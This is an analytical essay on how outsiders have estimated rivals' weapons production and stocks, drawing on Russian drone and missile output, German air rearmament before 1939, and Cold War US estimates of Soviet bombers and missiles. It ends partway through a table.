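Russia's use of newly made missiles seemed to confirm that its stocks were low. A Conflict Armament Research official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the pressure on Russian production "might not be indefinitely sustainable". The wartime analysts in London had used similar reasoning to check rumours that Germany was short of ammunition. They measured the time between manufacture and use, found that it was long for most types, and correctly concluded that there was no general shortage.

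That test is much more reliable when the ammunition is old. An army firing old shells must have had a stock of them, but one firing new shells may have run out of old ones or may be saving them. In June 2026, Russia was still firing Kh-101s only weeks after making them. Its stock of that missile may well have been small, but this did not mean it was short of cruise missiles in general.

### Alabuga's growing output

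Russia's main drone factory, in the Alabuga industrial zone, is a better-documented case because analysts can compare leaked plans, satellite images, wreckage and launch counts. Each source has gaps that the others help to fill. In September 2022, Ukrainian forces recovered an Iranian-made Shahed-136 attack drone with the Russian name "Geran-2" on its body, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. Anyone who relied on the marking alone would have wrongly concluded that Russia was already building these drones.

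Documents show that under a $1.75 billion deal with Iran in early 2023, Alabuga was to supply 6,000 drones by September 2025. Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso (2024), in *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones*, compared this plan with Ukraine's counts of Russian launches. Russia had launched about 4,000 drones by the end of 2023. The researchers subtracted 1,100 launched before Alabuga began deliveries and 600 that Iran had supplied in pieces for assembly at Alabuga. That left 2,300 built at Alabuga in nine months, or 256 a month. For January to August 2024, the same method gave about 444 a month, almost twice the planned 226.

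This assumes that Russia launches every drone it builds and that Alabuga builds them all, but neither is quite true. Launches rose from 426 in July 2024 to 790 in August, probably in part because Russia had been saving drones for larger attacks. Militarnyi's *Russia Ramps Up Production of Shahed Drone Clones at New Izhevsk Facility* reports that Russia has also begun making a version at Izhevsk. The launch totals therefore now combine output from at least two plants.

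Decoys made the counts harder to interpret from the summer of 2024. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* reports that Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, only 3,065 of them strike drones. Further figures, for 2026, come from CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, from HUR's account of Russian plans in Litnarovych's *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily*, and from BlackSeaNews' *Китай допоміг Росії вийти на виробництво щомісяця у Алабузі понад 3000 бензинових*.

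| Period | Drones a month | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–December 2023 | 148 | Alabuga, planned | Albright and colleagues |
| April–December 2023 | 256 | Alabuga, from launches | Albright and colleagues |
| January–August 2024 | 226 | Alabuga, planned | Albright and colleagues |
| January–August 2024 | 444 | Alabuga, from launches | Albright and colleagues |
| June–December 2025 | About 5,340 | All launches, including decoys | Institute for Science and International Security |
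| Early 2026 | Over 5,500 | Alabuga, reported output | CSIS |
| 2026 | About 5,000 | Strike drones from all plants, planned | Litnarovych |
| October 2026 | Over 6,500 | Alabuga, capacity for petrol and jet drones | BlackSeaNews |
| October 2026 | 10,000 | All plants, reported output | NV |

The 2026 figures differ by a factor of two, largely because some cover only strike drones or only Alabuga. Launch counts fit the highest figure best. Russia used more than 8,700 drones against Ukraine in October, including over 4,000 with jet engines, according to h.ua. It had more than 6,000 strike drones in stock that month (Центр журналистских расследований, *РФ накопичила до 700 балістичних та кілька тисяч крилатих ракет різних типів*, 2026). Because that stock is smaller than a month's launches, launch counts over a year should be a fair guide to output.

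If the figures for 2023 and October 2026 are roughly comparable, Alabuga's production doubled about every eight months. That is faster than the one-year doubling Davidson and Hadshar expect from fully automated industry. However, a single plant starting from almost nothing can grow much faster than a whole economy.

Outsiders noticed the factory early but repeatedly underestimated its growth. The leaked plan was too low by almost half within a year. In December 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security suggested that production might have reached its limit, because launches had been flat since the summer. By the following October, monthly launches were more than 60 per cent higher.

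Floor space was an even worse guide to output. CSIS measured the main assembly buildings and found that they grew by about 55 per cent in 2024, from 76,000 to 118,000 square metres. Reported output rose about twelvefold between that year and early 2026, though other halls in the zone took on some of the work.

### Disguised numbers and unused weapons

Russia has tried to stop analysts from reading its serial numbers. In 2023 it began grinding them off Kh-101 missiles, and later it used digits that looked random. Kyiv Post reports that analysts soon broke at least part of the new code. A missile shot down in January 2024 was numbered 3152639830011. Subtracting 5 from the seventh digit gives 4, for the fourth quarter, and subtracting 5 from the eighth gives 3, for 2023. One wreck is not enough to tell whether Russia also disguised the batch digits, but if it didn't, the missile came from the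 30th batch, compared with the 11th in November 2022. At 20 missiles a batch, that would mean Russia made about 380 in roughly a year.

A factory could defeat serial-number counts by using truly random numbers. It would need a database to match each number to a production date, but an automated plant would probably keep one anyway. Splitting production among many small workshops, as Ukraine does, also makes counting harder, because no single series of numbers covers the total. Parts from other firms are harder to disguise, because each supplier has its own markings. Dates on parts, such as a microchip marked "03-19" in one Kh-101 missile, can still show the earliest date the weapon could have been made.

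The most serious limitation is that analysts need to obtain some of the weapons. HUR says that Russia makes about 29 Kalibr cruise missiles a month and puts many of them into a strategic reserve, where they leave no wreckage to examine. A state preparing for a future war might not use any of its new weapons until the war began. If the total number it had ever built doubled each year, and it kept everything from the last two years in storage, even a perfect estimate from older weapons would give only a quarter of the true total.

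Exports could reveal some of this hidden production. If a state sold civilian robots from the same factories, rivals could buy a few and study the serial numbers on the motors and other parts. They might then estimate how many motors the factories had made, but not how many had gone into weapons.

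## German air rearmament, 1919–1939: hidden, then exaggerated

Weapons stored for a future war leave no wreckage to count, and Germany left very little wreckage for most of the interwar years. In 1919 the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having an air force. In 1939 Germany went to war with about 3,600 combat aircraft in its first line, meaning the squadrons ready for operations.

Foreign forecasts of German air strength were first too low and then too high, which fits the common summary that Germany first hid its air force and then exaggerated it. Counts of the aircraft Germany already had mostly did not follow this pattern, because by late 1934 the official British figures were close to the truth or somewhat above it.

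Barton Whaley, a historian of deception, divided German rearmament into three phases, each with its own way of misleading other countries.

### Inspectors in the country, 1919–1926

The Allies began with the right to send inspectors into Germany, an advantage few rivals have. By Whaley's account, the Allied control commission carried out more than 800 inspections in six weeks of September and October 1924. Many achieved little, because the people at the sites knew the inspectors were coming. The inspectors also lost time on rumours, including one about prams that could be reassembled as machine guns. The Allies had also shocked German officials by letting the German defence ministry set up a liaison office, the Army Peace Commission, which obstructed the visits at every opportunity.

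Much of what the inspectors wanted was outside Germany. The aircraft maker Anthony Fokker hid D.VII fighters, which the Allies particularly feared, in barns around the country. He then sent 120 of them to the Netherlands by train under tarpaulins, along with 400 engines. He left a few airframes behind so the inspectors would find something and not suspect the rest had gone.

After secret agreements with the Soviet Union in 1922, Germany set up a training and test centre at Lipetsk in Russia. Officers formally left the army before going there, and aircraft flew in disguised as mail planes. Lipetsk had its own customs office, so parts could bypass the usual border posts, where someone might have noticed them. To pay for this, officials overstated the cost of parts and labour in the ordinary state budget and diverted the surplus.

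Germany made other preparations openly. It subsidised civil aviation heavily, and by 1927 its airlines flew farther and carried more passengers than those of Britain, France and Italy combined, according to *The Luftwaffe*. In 1926 the Allies agreed to let German firms build fast aircraft for air shows and speed records, and these designs became the basis for military aircraft.

In these years Germany was preserving skills and designs rather than building a large force, so there was no industrial surge to detect. The Allied inspectors still judged its purpose correctly. In their final report, when they were withdrawn in January 1927, the inspectors wrote that Germany had never intended to disarm and had done everything it could to thwart them. But they had no conclusive proof of deceit, and the British and French governments ignored their findings.

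### Building without inspectors, 1927–1935

The Allies now depended on military attachés, whose travel the German authorities controlled. The defence ministry used a secret "blue" budget of 10 million reichsmarks to build airfields in parts of the country that attachés rarely visited. In 1932 it classified its officer lists, which would have shown that it had more officers than the treaty allowed and enough pilots for a growing air force.

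Large-scale production began only after Hitler took power in January 1933. The aircraft industry then had 4,000 workers, and that summer officials found that it could barely make 1,000 aircraft in its first programme, most of them trainers. Hitler feared that France would attack while Germany was still weak. In May 1933 Robert Knauss, who worked for the airline Lufthansa, proposed a fleet of 400 four-engined bombers to deter France and Poland from intervening. German industry could not build this fleet, but the proposal helps to explain why the government, which wanted a deterrent before it could make one, later exaggerated its air strength.

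By mid-1933 Germany was not trying very hard to hide its rearmament. According to *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939* (Purves, 1966), an official of the new German air ministry told the British air attaché in June of that year that it was useless to try to keep the programme secret. The attaché suspected that the German government had arranged the conversation to test Britain's reaction. On another occasion the attaché pointed out two new express mail planes, and an official's wife replied that she supposed they were the new single-seater fighters. So Britain knew of the build-up at least 21 months before Hitler announced it.

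Its size was harder to establish, partly because nobody knew how many civil aircraft to include. In 1934 the British Air Ministry thought about 250 German commercial aircraft could serve in a war. Captain Guest, a member of Parliament, put the number at 1,099 in March and 1,800 in July. Lord Rothermere's newspapers said roughly 2,400, nearly ten times the Air Ministry's figure. Interest in the question had faded by early 1935, as new warplanes became less like airliners. The Heinkel He 111 was an exception because its designers had planned for both uses. The airline version had a smoking lounge where the bomber had its bomb bay.

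### Display and bluff, 1935–1939

In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force. Hitler postponed a meeting planned for that month with Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, and his colleague Anthony Eden, but *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of the official RAF history, places both men in Berlin about a fortnight after the announcement. Hitler told them that his air force was already as strong as Britain's and that he was aiming for parity with France. Some later accounts say instead that he pleaded a cold and the meeting never took place.

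The first claim was false on any fair comparison. Germany had 584 operational aircraft in December 1934 and was making about 200 aircraft a month, including trainers and civil types, so it cannot have had more than 1,000 operational by March. Britain had at least 3,000, counting reserves. Hitler may have been comparing Germany's total with Britain's first line, or he may have been lying. His second claim played down his plans, since the force he eventually built was much larger than the French one he described as his goal.

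The air force then repainted Ju 52 transports to look like new bombers and flew them over crowds, together with fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. A hand-built Dornier Do 17 bomber outpaced foreign fighters at air shows, but the production version had smaller engines and was considerably slower. Officials also let the American aviator Charles Lindbergh tour factories and fly German aircraft. He concluded that Germany could mass-produce superior aircraft, and he told Allied officials that Germany was too strong for them to attack.

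Despite the displays, Germany still hid a great deal. Its published budget for 1936 was about 340 million reichsmarks, while a secret one came to more than 3 billion. A rival who believed the published figure would have had an estimate ratio of about 0.11. The published budget rose steadily through the decade, so it was a clue that spending was rising but a very poor guide to the amount. According to *The German Air Force* (1939), an article in a British aviation journal, sending information about the air force abroad was a form of high treason.

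### Counting the aircraft

The British Air Ministry believed Germany had at least 127 aircraft suitable for military use at the beginning of 1933. By February 1934 its estimate was 338, including 62 still under construction. In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister, gave Parliament two estimates, 600 and 1,000, and said the true number probably lay between them. The French government's estimate was 1,100.

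German records put the December total at 584 operational aircraft, so Baldwin's lower figure was almost exactly right. Purves gives a total of 565 and adds that many of these lacked engines or other parts. (The thesis dates this to the end of 1935, evidently a slip for 1934.)

The table compares these and later estimates with German figures. The figures for 1938 to 1940 come from *First-line Aircraft—British, German and Italian Air Forces*, an appendix to the RAF history, with transport aircraft subtracted. The highest French estimate, which CIH's *Munich Crisis* attributes to the French air minister, is the least well documented.

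| Date of estimate | Whose estimate | Aircraft | German figure | Estimate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1934 | British government | 600–1,000 | 584 (December 1934) | 1.0–1.7 |
| November 1934 | French government | 1,100 | 584 (December 1934) | 1.9 |
| Spring 1935 | British Air Ministry | 1,375 | At most 1,000 | About 1.4 or more |
| Early 1938 | General Weygand, France | 3,000 | 2,999 (September 1938) | 1.0 |
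| 1938 | French air minister | 6,500 | 2,999 (September 1938) | 2.2 |
| May 1939 | Manchester Guardian | 4,500–5,000 | About 3,600 (September 1939) | 1.3–1.4 |
| June 1940 | British air intelligence | 5,000 | 4,174 (August 1940) | 1.2 |

The official historians knew of no German strength return for any date between December 1934 and August 1938, so there is no good way to check estimates for 1936 and 1937. The British government also said little at the time. In November 1936, a minister confirmed that he had an estimate of German strength but declined to compare output, saying that the situation was constantly changing (Hansard (1936)).

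No official estimate in the table is too low, but the ratios depend heavily on which aircraft are counted. The Air Ministry's estimate of 1,375 for spring 1935 was too high for operational aircraft but well below the 1,888 that Germany had including trainers. *A Comparative Analysis of RAF and Luftwaffe Intelligence*, by the historian Cox, gives the true front-line figure for June 1940 as about 2,000, which would raise the ratio for that month from 1.2 to 2.5.

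Historians have had the same trouble judging Winston Churchill, who warned in the 1930s that official estimates were too low. His biographer Martin Gilbert argued that events had proved him right, because Germany had at least 4,300 first-line aircraft in September 1939. Overy (1984), in *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939*, replied that the true figure was 2,893 serviceable combat aircraft. This figure is lower than the 3,600 on strength because it counts only aircraft that were fit to fly. Gilbert's 4,300 is too high by either standard, and slightly too high even with transports included, which bring the total on strength to about 4,150.

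Radio gave Britain some of its best evidence. The RAF had been intercepting low-grade German signals since 1935. Before the war, German bombers and transports used their unit markings as call signs, so the RAF could build a fairly accurate list of units. In the summer of 1940, when British intelligence could also read some messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, it cut its estimate of the bombs Germany could drop in a day from 4,800 tons to 1,800.

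### Counting what the factories made

Estimates of production were less reliable, and the errors ran in both directions.

| Date of estimate | Whose estimate | Aircraft a month | German output a month | Estimate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1934 | British Air Ministry | 60 | 164 (average for 1934) | 0.37 |
| Spring 1935 | British Foreign Office | At least 200 | 265 (average for 1935) | 0.75 |
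| October 1938 | British ambassador in Berlin | About 1,000 | No more than 700–800 | At least 1.3 |
| April 1939 | The Economist | 600 | 700–800 (September 1939) | 0.75–0.86 |
| May 1939 | Manchester Guardian | 1,200 | 700–800 (September 1939) | 1.5–1.7 |

The first two ratios make the estimates look somewhat worse than they were, because output was rising quickly and the German figures are averages for the whole year. Germany built 1,968 aircraft in 1934, but only 840 of them, or 70 a month, were military types. If the Air Ministry meant only those, its estimate of 60 was good.

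In late 1933 the French General Staff said that German factories could very rapidly reach 2,500 aircraft a month if they switched to a wartime footing. The factories built an average of 31 a month that year. The French figure was an estimate of capacity, based on the much simpler aircraft that Germany had built in the First World War, but French officials and the Rothermere newspapers kept quoting it. When war broke out, Germany was still building less than a third of 2,500 aircraft a month.

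A member of Parliament made a similar leap in November 1938, when he put German output at about 5,000 aircraft a year on a single eight-hour shift and concluded that it could rise to 15,000 "at any moment" (Hansard (1938)). This assumes that the Germans could find two more shifts of skilled workers and enough metal for three times as many aircraft. British firms had seen the need for a double shift in 1938 but had struggled to find the labour for it.

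Estimates of the workforce were also far too high. Every figure given in May 1935 was at least 100,000, and one estimate put 132,000 workers in a single factory. *The Luftwaffe* gives 16,870 for the entire industry in 1934 and 204,100 by autumn 1938. Yet the same critics were roughly right about output, which they put at 100 to a little over 200 aircraft a month. They had better evidence on orders. One MP had learned of a requisition for 27,000 engine castings, enough for 3,000 engines, and said orders of this size were frequent.

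By 1939 published figures varied so much that a second article in the aviation journal, *The Production of Military Aeroplanes* (1939), called some of them "fantastic and even ridiculous". Other figures were more restrained, such as those an MP quoted in February from American War Department experts, who put late-1938 production at 500 aircraft a month for Germany and 250 for Britain. Neville Chamberlain, by then prime minister, refused to accept the comparison (Hansard (1939)). The Spectator's *Germany's Air Strength* (1939) reported The Economist's view that 800 a month was probably an exaggeration and 600 was more likely.

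### Forecasts that were too low, then too high

The forecasts changed far more than the counts did.

| Made in | Made by | First-line aircraft forecast | What Germany had | Estimate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1934 | British Air Staff | 1,440 by 1942 | About 3,600 by September 1939 | Below 0.4 |
| Late 1934 | British Air Ministry | 1,500–1,600 eventually | About 3,600 by September 1939 | Below 0.45 |
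| June 1936 | The Observer | 3,000 by the end of 1936 | About 3,000 in September 1938 | Well above 1 |
| May 1938 | Critics in Parliament | 6,000–8,000 by 1939 | About 3,600 in September 1939 | 1.7–2.2 |
| January 1939 | Göring's newspaper | 6,000 by 1940 | 4,174 in August 1940 | 1.4 |

The last forecast comes from a newspaper that represented the views of Hermann Göring, the German air minister. Schultz reported in *Hitler's War Fleet* that the newspaper also gave a figure of 3,000 front-line aircraft for the time of the Munich conference in September 1938, which was accurate. Its boastful forecast was for 1940, although by then Germany had also lost aircraft in a year of war.

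The British forecasts of 1934 were low mainly because the Air Staff assumed that Germany would build an air force as Britain would. The Air Staff believed a first-line squadron needed trained crews, a working airfield and at least two spare aircraft for every one in service. Germany could not provide these quickly, so the planners expected it to expand in orderly stages and then spend two years consolidating. They also thought Germany wanted equality with France, which was due to have 1,500 first-line aircraft in 1937. Hitler's remark to Simon and Eden about parity with France fitted this belief.

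Sir Edward Ellington, the head of the RAF, was more pessimistic than his own staff. He thought Germany could quickly build up to 2,000 aircraft in peacetime, and within about five years might be able to sustain that many in a war. Even his estimate was little more than half the number Germany had in 1939. His colleagues thought the estimate "unduly alarming" and did not send it to the Cabinet.

Forecasters also could not know how far Germany would go because, as in Kent's example of the airfield, Germany had not yet decided. In January 1934 its air ministry ordered 4,021 aircraft for the next two years, and a new programme replaced that plan in January 1935. Baldwin told Parliament in November 1934 that Britain would still have a margin of nearly 50 per cent in Europe a year later, but only if Germany did not accelerate. Six months later he announced that he had been "completely wrong". *The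 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'* points out that he had not been wrong, since Germany had accelerated, but that was little help to anyone who had planned on the 50 per cent margin.

After 1935, reliable information became harder to get out of Germany because the government tightened security and treated informers brutally. Journalists and MPs increasingly estimated the number of aircraft from the size of the industry. Purves notes that they cared little about how many aircraft were in organised squadrons, which was the Air Ministry's main measure. Their method overstates the strength of a new air force, because much of the early output goes into training and replacing crashed aircraft.

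It also encourages people to extend early growth rates too far. German output rose more than eightfold between 1933 and 1935, then took four more years to roughly triple. At the earlier pace, Germany would have been making about 19,000 aircraft a month in 1939. A rival watching the first robot factories would face the same difficulty, because fast growth from a very small base is a poor guide to later growth.

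### How much was deception?

German deception did little to cause the British Air Staff's low forecasts of 1934. Officials in Berlin were already telling the British attaché about the programme, and the Air Staff's errors came from its own ideas about how to build an air force. The secrecy of the 1920s may have contributed indirectly, since it hid how many pilots Germany had trained.

Bluff had more effect after March 1935, but mainly on people who were not counting aircraft. The Air Ministry, which had its own secret reports, flatly rejected Hitler's claim to parity, but the Cabinet preferred to believe him. The Foreign Office also generally accepted the claim, even though Sir Robert Vansittart, its senior official, had a private source in the German air ministry. Simon wrote in April that he saw no likely motive for the Germans to exaggerate.

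Yet the Foreign Office was right about how fast Germany was making aircraft, and its figure for output in 1935 was better than the Air Ministry's. It had suspected since 1934 that the Air Ministry was underestimating Germany's potential. The Air Ministry was right about how many aircraft Germany had, but each department treated its own part of the evidence as an answer to the whole question.

Fear of bombing made high figures easy to believe. Many people in Britain thought bombers could destroy whole cities and could not be stopped, so even a modest overestimate seemed to mean catastrophe. Vansittart also passed figures to Churchill, and the Foreign Office briefed journalists on the most disturbing reports. A number that appeared in both a newspaper and a speech by Churchill could look independently confirmed even when both had got it from the Foreign Office.

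The American strategist Roberta Wohlstetter offered an explanation that does not depend on what Germany showed or hid. She argued that British estimates stayed low because higher ones would have required the government to do something it did not want to do. This may explain why Ellington's figure never reached the Cabinet, but it does not explain the counts in the first table, which were not low, or the Cabinet's readiness to believe Hitler in 1935.

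### The industrial evidence

Britain's semi-secret Industrial Intelligence Centre collected economic intelligence, which was the right kind of evidence for judging how long Germany could keep expanding. But according to Wark's *British Military and Economic Intelligence* (1984), for most of the decade the chiefs of staff accumulated details from the Centre and the three service departments without trying to combine them into a single assessment.

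There was a good deal of evidence that shortages of raw materials constrained German rearmament. Germany had plenty of coal but had to import at least part of almost every other raw material, and it was short of the foreign currency to pay for them. By 1937 its steel industry was running at 83 per cent of capacity because it lacked ore. In June 1938 its fuel stocks would have met only a quarter of its needs on mobilisation. In January 1939 Hitler cut the armed forces' allocation of aluminium by 47 per cent and of steel by 30 per cent. Anyone who predicted 8,000 first-line aircraft needed to explain how Germany would get enough metal to build them.

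Economic evidence could also mislead. In April 1935 a Manchester Guardian correspondent reported that Germany could not finance its rearmament and that the pace was slowing, but output that year was 60 per cent higher than in 1934. The shortages were real, but the government could keep them from slowing rearmament for several years by putting weapons ahead of other uses.

Group Captain Vachell, the British air attaché in Berlin, made the best forecast of the period in February 1939. He reported that the German air force had made "steady though not spectacular progress" in 1938, that most of the new factories were already close to full capacity, and that output might dip while they retooled for new types of aircraft. He expected Britain and France to catch up after 1939. British output matched Germany's by the time war began that September. Unlike the forecasters of 1934, Vachell could judge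 how much spare capacity the factories had, because they had already been built.

### Did the errors matter at Munich?

In September 1938 Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. Historians disagree about how much the estimates influenced that decision. Wark (2010) argues in *The Ultimate Enemy* that faulty intelligence was crucial in shaping the policy of appeasement. Whaley says that Chamberlain took Lindbergh's assessment to the conference. The aviation journal wrote as early as 1939 that claims of German air superiority had helped to form opinion at the time of Munich.

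The official RAF history puts more weight on politics. In its account, Britain had fallen behind because the government wanted to save money, the country was divided over rearmament and ministers would not disrupt normal trade. It attributes all three to a failure to see how dangerous Nazi Germany was. Purves set out to trace how the estimates affected policy but found the task too long, and concluded only that the government had been well informed about most aspects of German rearmament.

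An accurate count would not have been very reassuring. At the end of September 1938 Germany had 2,999 first-line combat aircraft and Britain had 1,982, many of them overseas. General Weygand's estimate of German strength was almost exactly right. The larger error was about what those aircraft could do. In May 1939 General Felmy, whose air fleet would have had to attack Britain, held exercises which showed that he had too few bombers, that they lacked the range and that their crews were poorly trained, especially in instrument flying. *Luftwaffe Air Intelligence During the Battle of Britain* adds that the bombers would have had to fly without fighter cover and go around Belgium and the Netherlands, which put most of the critical targets out of reach.

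Intelligence errors probably influenced British policy at Munich, but more through beliefs about bombing and future production than through the number of German aircraft. Overestimates did not always encourage appeasement. In 1935 the Cabinet believed Hitler's false claim and therefore demanded 1,512 first-line aircraft at home by March 1937. The Air Staff, which was right about German strength that spring, had proposed a date two years later.

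### What Germany got wrong about Britain

German intelligence, by contrast, underestimated Britain's aircraft factories. In May 1939 Major Schmid, the head of Luftwaffe intelligence, reported that Britain and France could not catch up with Germany in the air for the next year or two. Within a year, according to Cox, British aircraft production was 50 per cent higher than Germany's.

In July 1940, at the start of the Battle of Britain, Schmid's department estimated that Britain was making between 180 and 300 fighters a month and expected this to fall because of air attacks and shortages of raw materials. Britain made 450 to 500 a month between July and September, so the estimate ratio was between 0.36 and 0.67. Schmid did not know about a large civilian organisation that repaired damaged aircraft and returned them to squadrons. By German calculations, Fighter Command should already have been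 gone, and the high command could not understand why it was still fighting. In early September, one of the two main air fleet commanders thought it had been destroyed, while the other thought it still had 1,000 aircraft.

This result did not require British deception. More than a dozen German intelligence agencies outside the armed forces competed with one another and shared little. Schmid also had a reputation for adjusting his reports to please Göring. Felmy's exercises had pointed to the right conclusion in 1939. When he repeated his warnings after war broke out, Hitler had him removed from his command, whereas Ellington's estimate had merely been left in a file.

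## American estimates of Soviet forces: what was counted and what was guessed

In the 1930s Britain had no good way to observe German airfields and factories from above. The United States began photographing the Soviet Union from aircraft in 1956 and from satellites in 1960, and its counts of existing Soviet weapons became very good. But its forecasts went from far too high to far too low within a few years, even though analysts could by then see the missile sites they were making forecasts about.

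The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates. The CIA usually issued one on Soviet nuclear forces each year. Steury (1996), a CIA historian who edited a collection of these estimates, explains that CIA staff drafted them from material supplied by all the intelligence agencies, including those of the army, navy and air force. An agency that disagreed could add a dissent. He adds that policymakers tended to want comprehensive analysis most when evidence was scarcest.

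Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares four decades of these estimates with the forces the Soviet Union turned out to have. The CIA published the review, but Garthoff is blunt about the agency's mistakes.

### The bomber gap

Between 1955 and 1957, American estimates projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, which could reach the United States. The public feared a "bomber gap" in Moscow's favour. The Soviet air force never had more than 150, plus about 50 used as refuelling tankers. The projections were about 5 times the actual number, or 3.5 to 4 times if the tankers count as bombers.

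Analysts knew little about what Soviet aircraft plants were making, so they reasoned from what they thought the Soviet air force needed. The US Air Force, which supplied the projections, relied on long-range bombers and expected the Soviet air force to do the same. It made a similar mistake about tanker aircraft. In 1954 the estimators thought the Soviet Union might have 850 by 1959, although Soviet crews had no experience of refuelling in the air. The Soviet Union acquired about 70.

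Over the same years the estimates were too low for medium bombers, which mainly threatened Europe and Asia. Estimators expected the number to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 it was more than twice that. The forecasts for heavy and medium bombers add up to about 1,450, and the Soviet Union ended up with at least 1,600. The estimators therefore came close to the total number of bombers Soviet industry would build but badly misjudged the mix of heavy and medium ones. An analyst who measured only factory floor space or aluminium deliveries could have made the same mistake.

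The CIA at first accepted the air force's projections. It then studied photographs of the aircraft plants taken by the U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. These photographs and other technical intelligence led the estimators to cut their figures, and by 1958 the estimates no longer showed a bomber gap.

### The missile gap

By then a worse alarm, about Soviet missiles, had begun. American radar in Turkey had been following Soviet missile tests since the mid-1950s. In their early estimates, made between October 1954 and March 1957, American analysts consistently predicted that the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) would be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right.

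The forecasts became less accurate after the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Garthoff describes the reaction as somewhat panicked. Estimators brought the expected date forward to 1958 or 1959, and in December they projected 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. The actual number in 1961 was four. The tests were good evidence that the missile could fly, but very little evidence of how many the Soviet Union would build.

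Soviet leaders had in fact decided to wait for a better missile. The first one, the SS-6, was bulky and needed so much supporting equipment that they deployed it at only one location. Flight tests stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959, which was a clue to its problems. The CIA, the army and the navy thought the engineers had run into trouble. The air force thought the tests had stopped because the missile worked and the Soviet Union was already deploying it.

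The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the second interpretation. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. According to a CIA history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a paper by the agency's own analysts accepted this claim as fact that June. Some who heard the claim had their own reasons to believe it, as with Hitler's boast in 1935 about parity in the air.

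The armed services had an interest in these estimates because the size of the Soviet missile force would affect their shares of the defence budget. In a 1960 estimate, the air force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, the army and navy expected about 50, and the CIA's figure lay in between. Only four existed, so the air force's figure was 50 times the true number and the army and navy's was about 12 times. A high figure suited the air force because it would have received much of the money for an American response, while the army and navy, which were competing with it for funds, benefited from a low one. The army and navy were closer to the truth, but this does not show that they had better evidence. According to Bird and Bird, the agencies had little to go on except a few test flights and rough estimates of how many missiles Soviet industry could make.

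To turn those rough capacity figures into a forecast, analysts had to assume how much of the capacity the Soviet Union would use. The high forecasts assumed a near-maximum effort, much as the French General Staff had done in 1933 with its figure of 2,500 German aircraft a month.

Caution pushed the numbers up further. Garthoff writes that estimators thought an underestimate could lead to defeat, whereas an overestimate would only mean spending too much on defence. Although that is a reasonable argument for buying extra weapons, it is a poor way to make an estimate, because readers cannot tell how much of the number comes from evidence and how much from caution. Some may then add a safety margin of their own.

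### What the cameras settled

The U-2 could not settle the argument about Soviet missiles. It worked well when analysts already had some idea where to look. In early August 1957, for example, a U-2 searching along a railway line in Kazakhstan photographed the ICBM test range at Tyuratam, three weeks before Moscow announced its first successful test. But the flights never covered most of the areas where the Soviet Union might have put operational missiles. President Eisenhower stopped them for 16 months at the height of the argument, partly because of Soviet protests, and they ended after Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

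CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, succeeded that August after more than a dozen failures. It dropped its film back to Earth in a capsule. The first successful mission brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over the country combined, although the satellite's pictures were much less sharp.

Bird and Bird point out that analysts now had to prove a negative, that there were no large missile deployments. Partial coverage could do this if the sites were scattered, although Bird and Bird argue that only complete coverage of every possible site would be enough. If the Soviet Union had ten launch complexes, scattered at random, and CORONA had photographed half the country clearly, analysts who could recognise any complex they saw would have had about a one in 1,000 chance of missing all ten. If there had been only one complex, the chance of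 missing it would have been one in two. A partial search can therefore rule out a large, scattered force long before it can rule out a small one, unless the owner has put everything where the cameras have not yet had a clear view.

As the pictures accumulated during 1961, sites that some analysts had suspected were for missiles turned out to have other uses or to be in an early stage of construction. That spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few working ICBMs. The June 1961 estimate still projected up to 400 launchers by mid-1964, but a new one in September cut the figures sharply. By then the real gap was in America's favour, and according to Bird and Bird it probably had been since 1959.

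CORONA's early cameras were designed to distinguish objects 20 to 25 feet across, and the last could distinguish objects of five to seven feet. By September 1964, according to Haines and Leggett in *Watching the Bear*, the satellites had photographed all 25 Soviet ICBM complexes then in existence. In 1968 American intelligence could report with confidence that the Soviet Union had established no new ones in the past year.

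The photographs were less useful for judging what the missiles could do. From 1961 analysts argued about whether a new missile, the SS-8, carried a warhead of about 3,500 pounds or one of about 17,500. Agencies drew different conclusions from the tracking data and radio signals from its test flights. Three meetings of experts in 1963 persuaded most agencies that the warhead was the smaller one. The air force and the Defense Intelligence Agency held out until November 1964, when the Soviet Union paraded the missile in Moscow and revealed its size.

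A correct count of units could also mislead. American analysts were probably right that the Soviet army had about 175 divisions, but they thought these divisions had on average 70 per cent of their full strength, and later work put the figure at about half that. In January 1960 Khrushchev said that he had 3,624,000 men under arms, when the American estimate was 4,325,000. The CIA pressed the services to justify their numbers in detail, and in many cases they could not. A special estimate then concluded that Khrushchev's figure was substantially correct.

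The analysts later found that they had also missed a much larger change. Soviet forces had grown from less than 4 million men in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then shrunk to about 4 million by the late 1950s. The American estimate stayed between 4 and 4.5 million during the early and middle 1950s. It was at least a quarter too low at the peak and somewhat too high by 1960, mainly because it had not followed the changes in the Soviet total. Even a correct count of military units did not show how many men were in them, just as a correct count of factories would not show how full they were.

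### Good counts and low forecasts

Estimates of the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe and Asia show how much the forecasts depended on construction that analysts could already see. These medium- and intermediate-range missiles could not reach the United States. In February 1960 estimators concluded that Moscow needed 250 launchers for them and would build no more. The force peaked at 709 in 1964.

| Date of estimate | Launchers expected at the peak | Estimate ratio |
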